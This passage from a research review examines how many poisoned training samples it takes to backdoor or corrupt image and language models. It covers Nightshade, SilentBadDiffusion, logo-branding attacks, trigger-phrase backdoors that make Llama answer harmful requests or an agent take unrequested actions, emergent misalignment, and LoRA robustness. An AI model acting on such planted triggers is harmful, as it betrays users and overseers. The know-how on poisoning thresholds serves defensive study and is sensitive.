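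GPT-4o did better when it was given several pictures together and asked about the whole group. Once it had found the logo in one picture, it recognised it in others, though not in all. The demonstration used a few examples, but the result makes sense because the fault is the logo's repetition, which a single picture cannot show.

Jang and colleagues also trained a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, and the second model drew the logo too. The effect was comparable to that of a training set with the same share of logos. Since the logo appears only about half as often in a model's output as in its training set, it should become rarer with each generation of models unless someone selects pictures that contain it.

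### Tying the logo to a phrase

The attack needs far fewer pictures if the logo goes with a phrase. In one version, only pictures with "backpack" in the caption got the logo. In another, only the captions of the logo pictures contained "4K, high quality", which many users add to their prompts. These are the success rates on the Midjourney set, in per cent:

| Share of training pictures with the logo | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
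| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| 10% | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| 25% | 65.0 | 78.5 |

With a trigger phrase, putting the logo in 5% of the pictures (about 150) had as much effect as putting it in all 3,000 without one. Most of the clean pictures had no bearing on the phrase, so they no longer counteracted the logo when a prompt contained the phrase.

### A copyrighted picture in pieces

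An older attack, SilentBadDiffusion, also depends on phrases, and its experiments varied the count and the share separately. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) imagine a copyright owner who wants grounds to sue a company that trains image models. (This Wang is not the first author of the Lethal Dose Conjecture.) The attack divides a copyrighted picture into about five elements. Each poisoned picture shows one element in an otherwise new scene, with a caption that names the element. None of the poisoned pictures is a close copy of the original, but a prompt that lists all the elements can lead the trained model to recombine them.

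Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 20 target pictures in each of two settings and generated 100 pictures per target. They counted a picture as a reproduction if a copy-detection network gave it a similarity above 0.5. This threshold is fairly strict, since a generated picture they scored from the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, reached only 0.47.

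In the first setting, the target was a Pokémon character and the clean data were 842 pictures of other Pokémon. Reproductions made up 9% of the output when 5% of the set was poisoned, 33% at 10% and 37% at 15%. In the second, the targets were Midjourney pictures and the clean data were 3,000 unrelated pictures from the web. The rates at the same poisoning levels were 17%, 48% and 55%. As the paper defines it, a 5% share is about 44 poisoned pictures in the first setting and 158 in the second.

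Two further experiments used larger sets, with these results:

| Poisoned pictures (average) | Clean pictures | Share | Reproductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

In this attack, too, the share of poisoned pictures predicts the success rate much better than their number does. With the number fixed at 118, making the data set 12 times as large cut the success rate by a factor of 22. The sets in the third and sixth rows have almost the same share of poisoned pictures and similar success rates, although one has more than three times as many poisoned pictures as the other.

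If all the runs had the same number of steps, the model saw poisoned pictures fewer times as their share fell, so the results can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of exposures. If the runs had the same number of epochs, the clean pictures must have counteracted the poisoned ones. That would be plausible, since ordinary pictures share many words and objects with the elements.

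A success rate of 1.13% can be enough for the imagined attacker, who needs only one convincing copy and can generate as many pictures as necessary. If the fault were accidental, the same rate would be a minor nuisance to the user.

The base model made a large difference. With 10% of the set poisoned, the Pokémon success rate rose from 8.57% on Stable Diffusion v1.1 to 32.85% on v1.4, and the rate for Midjourney targets rose from 18.14% to 47.61%. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are easier to attack because they are better at combining the elements of a prompt. The general claim in their title is somewhat broader than the evidence supports, since the evidence comes from five versions of one model. The results do show that a count or share measured on one base model may not apply to another.

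### Fifty pictures for one concept

The best-known result of this kind involves a much smaller share of poisoned samples. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tries to make a model draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, such as cats for "dog". The paper proposes the method as a way for artists and publishers to deter companies from collecting their pictures for training without permission. About 50 poisoned samples were enough to make SDXL fail on a chosen concept most of the time.

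Shan and colleagues first tested plain mislabelling, such as pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a model from scratch on a million captioned pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept they attacked. When they added 500 mislabelled pictures for a concept, 77% of the model's output for that concept was wrong according to a CLIP classifier. With 1,000, the figure was 92%.

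Nightshade's samples look like ordinary pictures of dogs and have correct captions, but faint changes make the image model process them as cats. The samples are also chosen to be consistent with one another, so their gradients point in the same direction, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel. Across four models, 50 such samples made 70 to 80% of the output wrong, and 200 samples made more than 84% wrong. Three of the four were existing models, including SDXL, that Shan and colleagues trained further on 100,000 new pictures (50,000 according to their appendix).

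The success rates are generous because a picture counted as a success whenever the classifier did not recognise the right concept in it, so both a deformed dog and a cat could count. Clean models also failed this test up to 8% of the time.

Shan and colleagues attribute the low numbers to what they call concept sparsity, meaning that even a huge data set can contain few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has about 600 million captioned pictures, only 0.1% of the captions contain "dog", and more than 92% of nouns occur in fewer than 0.04% of them.

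### Share within the concept

A weight of 1/n per sample suggests that 50 pictures among 100,000 should hardly matter. But most of those 100,000 pictures have almost no gradient on how the model draws a dog. Suppose that m clean pictures do, and k poisoned ones. The average gradient on the weights for "dog" is then

(m · g_clean + k · g_bad) / n

where g_clean and g_bad are the mean gradients of the two groups. The weights settle where the part in brackets is zero, and n has no effect on that point. It only affects how often training gets to these pictures. In the first toy model, with clean values of 0 and bad values of 10, θ for this concept would settle at 10k/(m + k) instead of 10k/n. The share that matters is therefore k/(m + k), the share within the concept.

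Shan and colleagues measured how many poisoned samples they needed to spoil 90% of the output for a concept. The number grew linearly with the number of related clean pictures and averaged about 2% of it. For the model trained from scratch, with 2,260 clean pictures per concept, that is 45 poisoned ones:

- share of the whole set: 45 / 1,000,045 = 0.0045%
- share within the concept: 45 / 2,305 = 2.0%

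The poisoned share of the dog pictures is more than 400 times the poisoned share of the whole data set. Adding another million pictures of furniture and landscapes would halve the share of the whole data set but wouldn't change the share of the dog pictures, and a single pass of training would still use each poisoned picture once. If somebody instead added 2,260 more clean pictures of dogs, the attacker would need about 90 poisoned ones to keep the same share of the dog pictures.

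Poisoned pictures compete with clean pictures of the same concept, but their share of that concept's data doesn't predict how often the attack succeeds. In one experiment, a 2% share spoiled 90% of the output, while in a data set without a trigger, a logo appeared in a smaller share of the output than of the training data. Poisoned pictures produce gradients that point in similar directions, unlike clean pictures, so each poisoned picture affects the model much more than a clean one does.

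The same reasoning makes the SDXL result less surprising. Shan and colleagues put the average number of related pictures in the original training data of such models at 986,000 per concept, or about 0.16% of 600 million. If the 100,000 new pictures had the same mix, they included about 160 for the concept. Fifty poisoned samples would then make up nearly a quarter of the pictures related to that concept in the further training. The original pictures had given the model a good starting point, but they were no longer in the training data to offset the poisoned samples.

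Poisoning one concept also affects related concepts. When 200 poisoned samples targeted a single concept, 96% of SDXL's images for that concept were wrong, as were 94% for its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog". For unrelated concepts, which were the large majority, the figure was 5%, no worse than for a clean model. Shan and colleagues also report that attacking 250 concepts at once degrades the whole model. At 100 samples per concept, however, such an attack adds 25,000 poisoned images to 100,000 clean ones, making a fifth of the set poisoned.

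Accidental faults should follow the same rule, although none of these experiments tested it. If only three of 3,000 pictures have captions containing the word "lighthouse" and one of the three is bad, a third of that concept's examples are bad.

### Detection and durability

Shan and colleagues tested several ways of finding the poisoned pictures before training. Removing samples with unusually high loss caught 47% of the poisoned ones and lost 10% of the clean ones. That left 159 of 300 poisoned samples, which was still enough to poison the model. A filter that checks whether picture and caption match also caught 47% of Nightshade's samples, but it caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled ones, so an accidental wrong caption is much easier to find than a disguised one.

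Once a model had learned the wrong association, more clean data removed it only slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 samples and then trained it on another 200,000 clean pictures. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Later work found that the disguise was weak. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on pictures they had altered with the publicly available tools. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging a clean one, and could also remove the alterations. When the University of Cambridge announced the result in June 2025, it said that Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool, had been downloaded almost nine million times in total.

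Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, offer as a reason that the alterations, which look random to a person, have a regular structure that follows the content of the picture. Using both tools on the same picture made the structure easier to detect. Another possible defence is to change the part of the model that compresses pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that a hardened version of this part resisted Nightshade in fine-tuning runs on 10,000 pictures.

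These defences target faint alterations, so they would presumably do nothing about a visible logo or a wrong caption. Cleaning the pictures also does not repair a model that has already trained on them.

Jang and colleagues make a different criticism, reporting that Nightshade makes a model produce one fixed picture of a cat, even when the prompt asks for a dog playing in a pool. They also report that the attack becomes less effective or spoils image quality when the target pictures vary. Shan and colleagues report success rates of at least 89% on varied prompts, but they measured only whether the dog was missing, so both could be right. Shan and colleagues also generated a separate target picture for each sample, while Jang and colleagues describe the method as using a single fixed one.

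Chen and colleagues, whose own attack spreads through malicious adapters, object that Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion both assume an attacker who can manipulate massive public data sets. The objection is fair for attacks on a large company's model, but less so for attacks on a shared set of 78 pictures.

### Comparing the three attacks

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Share of the fine-tuning set | Trigger | Base model | Result |
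| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent Branding, tarot cards | about 20 of 78 | 25% | none | SDXL | logo in 14% of pictures |
| Silent Branding, Midjourney set | about 750 of 3,000 | 25% | none | SDXL | logo in 11% |
| Silent Branding with a phrase | about 150 of 3,000 | 5% | "backpack" | SDXL | logo in 49% |
| SilentBadDiffusion | 118 beside 10,000 clean | 1.2% | a list of the picture's elements | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | near-copy in 16% |
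| Nightshade | 100 beside 100,000 clean | 0.1% | the concept's ordinary name | SDXL | wrong concept in 85% |

Nightshade has the highest success rate in the table and the smallest share of poisoned samples. Its test only requires the model to get something wrong, while the other two require a particular logo or a recognisable copy of one picture, so its higher rate doesn't make it the stronger attack. Shan and colleagues also optimised every sample for its effect on the model, so their count of 100 isn't directly comparable with the counts of 118 and 150.

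The table also can't isolate the effect of the trigger, because only Jang and colleagues ran the same attack with and without one. In their trigger-free runs, the poisoned share within the concept equals the poisoned share of the whole set, because every clean picture competes with the poisoned ones. The share within the concept is unknown for SilentBadDiffusion, because nobody counted the clean pictures that contain the same elements.

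The attacks also used different base models, and the success of SilentBadDiffusion varied almost fourfold between versions of Stable Diffusion. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing even their own results across base models, because the architectures and image sizes differ. Training lengths varied too, so a difference in success between two of these attacks could come from how many times the model saw the poisoned samples as easily as from their number or their share of the data set.

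## Language-model experiments on the number and the share of bad samples

In the image experiments, the share of bad samples usually predicted the damage better than their number did. The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models trained on very different amounts of clean text. They found that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned samples and that their share hardly mattered.

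### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models were trained on more text. Each collection contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

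They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size had passed 200 by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold drop in share that did not weaken the backdoor.

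Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have compensated for the dilution. However, the result was much the same when models of the two smaller sizes were trained on half and on double the standard amount of text. The fine-tuning experiments are a more thorough test, because they keep the model fixed and vary the amount of clean data by a factor of 100.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 samples

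Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion weights that already refuses most harmful requests. Their sets contained three kinds of data:

- ordinary instructions with ordinary answers
- harmful requests without the trigger, with refusals
- harmful requests with the trigger, with harmful answers

Only the third kind was poisoned. There were always as many refusals as poisoned samples, and the rest were ordinary instructions. Training ran for one epoch with a batch size of 32.

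Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate. To summarise the runs, the researchers searched for a simple formula that fitted them. With n samples in the set, k of them poisoned, they got

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−q), with q = 0.86^k

The formula gives these success rates:

| Poisoned samples | Set of 1,000 | Set of 10,000 | Set of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
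| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Most of the rise in the success rate comes between 10 and 30 poisoned samples. The rate reaches 80% with about 30 poisoned samples in the set of 1,000 and 34 in the set of 100,000, although their share falls from 3% to 0.03%. At 10 poisoned samples, however, the success rate is almost three times as high in the smallest set as in the largest, so the size of the set may still matter when there are only a few bad samples.

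The formula is only a rough guide. Its output cannot exceed 86%, yet one model trained with 100 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Poisoning this model took more bad samples than poisoning Llama, but again the amount of clean data made little difference. They could not explain the higher number, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

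In another test, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to answer in German when an English question contained the trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Most settings had two or three runs, but the largest set often had only one.

### Learning rate and the order of the samples

The number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant only for a given training recipe. In the German test with 1,000 samples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Lower learning rates also raised the number for Llama. The toy model of a feature that only bad samples affect correctly predicts an increase but overestimates its size, giving a 16-fold increase for the German test instead of the observed 4.5-fold.

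The order of the samples also mattered, and spreading the poisoned samples through the whole run worked best. When they all came at the start, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor and had almost eliminated it after 100,000 clean samples. When they all came at the end, 100 or more were very effective but 20 were not, even though 20 at the start could succeed. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this difference. If the learning rate fell towards zero during the run, poisoned samples at the end had little effect, however many there were.

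Bad samples in real data sets can also be bunched together, for example when someone appends a bad batch of files and the training software does not shuffle the data. The same number of bad samples could then do more or less harm than in these shuffled runs.

### Why the size of the set can cancel out

These results seem to contradict the rule that each sample has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. But the rule may still hold, with the longer run offsetting the smaller weight of each sample, as in the toy calculation for 250 bad samples and a single pass. Souly and colleagues do not offer this interpretation.

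This works only if the clean samples do not push back, and here they hardly can, because the trigger appears in none of them.

Recipes for fine-tuning on a few images usually fix the number of steps instead. Suppose 50 samples are bad, and training always runs for 1,000 steps with 32 samples per batch:

| Set size | Total exposures of the 50 bad samples, one epoch | Total exposures, 1,000 steps |
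| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 16 |

If the number of training steps is fixed, a larger data set could protect against a backdoor even if its clean samples are unrelated to the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not fix the number of steps in their fine-tuning experiments, so this part of the interpretation is untested.

Every run had as many matched refusals as poisoned samples, so half of the samples with harmful requests were always poisoned. The refusals were the most relevant clean data in the set, because they show what the model should do with a harmful request when the trigger is absent. The runs therefore varied the poisoned share of the whole set but not the poisoned share within the concept, here harmful requests, which was the share that mattered for Nightshade. Adding 100,000 refusals instead of 100,000 ordinary instructions might have given a different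 result.

A later step in the same research suggests that relevant clean data can have a large effect. The researchers took GPT-3.5-Turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned samples among 10,000 and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these samples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, although thousands of ordinary samples had not prevented the models from learning it. The comparison is imperfect because the corrective samples came last, so no later training could undo their effect.

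### The hypothesis about successive steps

Souly and colleagues' own hypothesis concerns how poisoned samples are distributed over batches. They continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across runs, they varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

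The number of poisoned samples the model had seen again predicted success much better than their share of the data did. But when each poisoned batch contained more of these samples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. The researchers suggest that learning it takes a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and packing the same samples into fewer batches leaves fewer such steps.

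This may also help explain why 20 poisoned samples failed when placed at the end of fine-tuning. Together with their 20 refusals, they fill little more than one batch of 32, so the model takes only one or two steps on them. If they were spread through the run, they would contribute to up to 20 steps.

In the toy model with plain gradient descent, packing poisoned samples into fewer batches should make little difference, because ten in one batch move the weights about as far as ten in separate batches. Packing could matter with Adam or gradient clipping, because a batch with many poisoned samples would then move the weights only a little further than a batch with a few. The hypothesis about successive steps is compatible with the interpretation based on uncontested features, since the first concerns how many steps the model needs and the second concerns whether clean data undo them.

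### Replications with other behaviours

In *SilentCall*, a replication from September 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found a much higher number. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights that carries out computer tasks. The poisoned conversations taught it to take an unrequested extra action when a date cue was present. In 161 runs with LoRA, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as learned if it appeared in at least 90% of tests with the cue.

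No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even when nearly half of the set was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned conversations. Results also varied widely with the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign conversations, differing only in seed, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The backdoor generally took hold more often as the share of poisoned samples rose, despite one dip. It took hold in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15%, in about half of those between 45% and 55%, and in 21 of the 24 above 55%. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that sorting the runs by share gives no steady trend. The number of benign conversations varied only by a factor of four, so runs with many poisoned samples mostly had a high share too. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned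 samples, which is better evidence that the number matters.

The share, or more exactly the balance of poisoned and benign samples, had a separate effect. It determined whether the learned behaviour stayed tied to the cue:

| Benign conversations | Runs that learned the backdoor | Of these, runs with the behaviour in at most 2% of tests without the cue | Median rate without the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
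| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the benign ones, the model usually took the extra action even without the cue. This fits the two toy models. The benign conversations give no evidence against the link between the cue and the action, so whether the model learns that link depends on the number of poisoned samples. The balance between the two kinds of data matters on ordinary requests, because there the benign conversations do give evidence against taking the action.

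*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), another fine-tuning study, reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned samples for sets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

More demanding behaviour may need far more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights that was trained on 100 billion tokens and then trained further. With 0.01% of the corpus poisoned, the backdoor appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts. If the 0.01% is a share of tokens, it equals 10 million poisoned tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The later training may have removed part of what the model had learned, and each setting was run only once. The comparison does not show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples was too low, because the corpus size was fixed.

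### Theories of the near-constant number

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, set out to explain why small poisoned shares can be enough. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. A trigger of strength α shifts a share π of the inputs from one class, which also get the wrong label. For a given success rate, a purely linear model needs

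α proportional to π^(−1/2)

while a model that can learn a feature specific to the trigger needs only

α proportional to π^(−1/4)

If the share of bad samples falls by a factor of 100, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the model that learns features needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on standard image datasets, small neural networks that learn features showed the same advantage.

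Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the experiments on large models, but it does not imply that the number of poisoned samples needed is constant. With the trigger held fixed, their formula still requires a fixed share of poisoned samples, so doubling the clean data would double the number needed. They analyze a neuron at the exact minimum of its average loss, so the length of training has no effect. If the near-constant number comes from the longer training runs used with larger data sets, a theory of this kind cannot explain it.

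In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study poisoning that does damage without a trigger. They compare poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length, and measure how much worse the poisoned models predict ordinary text. They prove that, for smooth losses near an ideal minimum, the damage generally grows with the square of the poisoned share. The damage also grows this way in the toy model where clean and bad samples compete, because the weight moves in proportion to the bad share and the clean loss grows with the square of that movement. Cutting the share to a tenth therefore cuts the damage to a hundredth.

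In their pretraining runs, the damage did scale as a power of the share of bad samples, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the data and to training that stops before it reaches a minimum. The theory is about the share, but the runs do not show whether the share or the number matters, because the two rise together for a given model and training length.

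### A one-sided topic in a large set

Most accidentally bad samples contain no trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on very small harmful sets can weaken a language model's safety training. But we cannot tell from a set of only harmful samples how much good data would prevent the damage.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on mostly benign data sets that contained a small share of bad samples. One of their scenarios, which they call imperfect curation, involves no attacker. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news, but its training articles happen to favour one side on some issues.

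To imitate this, the researchers used another language model to write hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, in the style of a Fox News personality. Each training set had 5,000 samples. Up to 100 were these answers and the rest were passages from books, so the share of bad samples ranged from 0 to 2%. The researchers trained models on these sets for five epochs, then scored the political bias of the models' answers to 50 new questions about Biden.

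Across the three kinds of bad data in the study, larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour more readily. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception and probably showed the opposite trend. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned a significant bias from the one-sided answers.

Every set had 5,000 samples, so 2% always meant 100 bad samples, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their number from that of their share. It does show that a fault can have almost no samples contradicting it, even when it has no trigger. Passages from books contain little or nothing about Biden, so nearly all the evidence on that topic was one-sided. Adding more book passages would have lowered the share of bad samples without adding any balanced answers. But in the company's case, some of the articles would presumably present the other side, and the number of those articles would matter.

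Larger models may need fewer poisoned samples, which could offset a small loss from dilution in the pretraining experiments. Souly and colleagues regard the findings on model size and pretraining as compatible.

### Mixtures of good and bad answers

The share of bad samples matters more when good and bad samples answer the same kind of question. Several studies of this case measure emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on examples of a narrow fault, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts.

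Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law. The share of correct answers ranged from 10% to 90%. In finance, health and law, harmful behaviour outside the subject became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers (4,500 samples) were wrong. Wrong code did not visibly cause such behaviour. Knowledge of the subject declined at a smaller share of wrong answers, and recovered reliably only when at least half of the answers were correct.

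The paper contradicts itself on smaller shares of wrong answers. According to the abstract, 10 to 25% wrong answers dramatically reduce performance in the subject but not moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, while the discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. The study also uses the original GPT-4o in place of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so some of the apparent damage could come from fine-tuning itself. The finding that broad misbehaviour needs a large majority of wrong answers is more credible than any claim about the lower shares.

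Even so, the contrast with backdoors is large. The sets with 10% wrong answers contained 600 bad samples, more than twice the number that backdoored a model with 13 billion weights. They also contained 5,400 correct answers, which were direct evidence against giving wrong ones.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 benign samples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Like the German questions with English answers, these samples came last, which probably increased their effect.

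A low average can still hide a problem in particular situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On average, misalignment increased with the fraction of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate fraction, and on others it appeared suddenly above a threshold. In another experiment, harmful fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, and the researchers compared the model's answers in marine and ordinary contexts.

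More broadly, they found that common remedies, including mixing in good data, can leave misalignment that appears only in contexts like those of the bad data. The good conversations train the model against harmful behaviour in general, but not in the rare context that only the bad samples cover. Mixing in good data could therefore turn an accidental fault into something like a backdoor, though no one chose the trigger.

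Bad samples also differ in how much they affect the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated the influence of individual training examples and concluded that simply dividing them into benign and bad does not identify which ones cause broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Two models trained on mixtures with the same share of bad data are therefore not necessarily equally safe, even if their average scores match.

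### Thresholds compared

The experiments with a reported threshold differ widely in both the number and the share:

| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour | Bad samples needed | Share of the set | Exposures per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | gibberish after a trigger | more than 100, at most 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% with 250 | 1 |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | harmful answers after a trigger | 30–34 for 80% success | 0.03–3% | 1 |
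| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | German after a trigger | 50–90 for 80% success | 0.05–9% | 1 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | extra action after a cue | at least 750 | 19–49% with 750 | 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | broad misbehaviour, no trigger | more than 4,500 | more than 75% | 1 |

The required number of bad samples was "near-constant" only in that it changed little when the researchers added clean data to one particular setup. It changed a great deal with the behaviour, the model and the learning rate, so neither 30 nor 250 is a general limit below which bad samples are harmless.

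The thresholds also don't show how strongly the dog owner's watermarked photograph affects the model. One photograph is far below every threshold, but a typical run uses it 200 times, while no run in the table uses any sample more than twice. Training on 200 different samples with the same trigger shows the model that trigger in many settings, whereas training 200 times on one photograph also teaches it everything else in the photograph. The language-model experiments did not test which has the stronger effect.

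## Experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

People who fine-tune on small data sets often use LoRA, so some of the sensitivity they attribute to the size of the data set could come from LoRA. LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which might keep a model from learning a stray detail or might push it towards whatever is easiest to learn.

Two papers on language models seem to give opposite answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but handles wrong labels worse. (This is a different Liang from the first author of the few-shot experiments with wrong labels.) Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, warn that a single stray token can control a LoRA-tuned model.

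### What a low rank does to the gradients

Liang and colleagues define training-time robustness by how much the weight updates change when altered samples replace clean ones:

M = average of ‖ΔΘ − ΔΘ̃‖ over the training steps

Here ΔΘ is the update from the clean set and ΔΘ̃ the update from the altered one. A robust model has a small M.

Because M changes with every step, they replace it with a quantity based on the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on two inputs, so it measures how strongly training on one input affects the output on the other. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training and depends only on the architecture, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights.

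The effect of LoRA is easiest to see in a single layer. Full fine-tuning compares two inputs x and x′ through the product xᵀx′. Under LoRA, B starts at zero, so at first only B receives a gradient, and B sees an input only after A has reduced it to r numbers. The comparison becomes

xᵀAᵀAx′

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and a LoRA rank of 8, LoRA's matrix A keeps 8 input directions and drops the other 4,088. With the usual starting variance of 1/(3 × 4,096), LoRA's kernel gives each kept direction a weight of about a third, while the kernel for full fine-tuning gives every direction a weight of 1. The two kernels are identical only if the rank equals the layer's width and the starting variance is three times the usual value.

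A backdoor works if the model can treat an input and its triggered copy differently, which requires the two to have nearly independent gradients. Wrong labels do the most damage when their gradients overlap with those of clean samples and oppose them. LoRA restricts weight updates to fewer directions, so gradients overlap more, which should hinder backdoors and make wrong labels more harmful. In terms of the toy models, a low rank leaves less capacity for a separate weight w that only the bad samples change.

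This intuition is more convincing than the formal argument. Liang and colleagues treat a large kernel value between a clean sample and its altered copy as a sign of low robustness. But for gradients of fixed length, a larger inner product means the two updates are closer together, which makes M smaller. The theorem is easier to defend as a claim about size. LoRA's kernel is smaller, so any sample, good or bad, changes the layer less, though a higher learning rate can offset this.

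The main proof also assumes an infinitely wide network in which only one layer differs between the two methods. An appendix extends the proof to LoRA on all linear layers and to the attention layers of language models. Liang and colleagues concede in their conference slides that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the kernel theory.

### Tests with triggers and wrong labels

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, on yes-or-no classification tasks. The main ones were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same). They used a LoRA rank of 8 by default and repeated each run five times.

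Researchers flipped between 5% and 35% of the training labels at random. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. The gap was small on SST-2 and larger on QNLI and QQP.

In the backdoor tests, between 0.1% and 0.45% of the training samples had a trigger added and their labels changed to "1". The tests measured accuracy on test samples with the trigger, where a fully backdoored model would always answer "1". LoRA's accuracy was up to 30% higher than full fine-tuning's on tasks such as SST-2 and QQP, while the two methods were about equal on CoLA. Neither method lost accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

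Four other kinds of backdoor gave these accuracies on triggered inputs, in per cent:

| Backdoor | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several triggers combined | 82.91 ± 6.77 | 89.14 ± 1.86 |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.34 ± 0.93 | 85.51 ± 1.79 |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.37 ± 0.11 | 53.13 ± 2.35 |
| Trigger on correctly labelled samples | 91.78 ± 0.47 | 92.39 ± 0.28 |

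LoRA did better each time, but the trigger in the instruction defeated both methods, and the one on correctly labelled samples hardly affected either.

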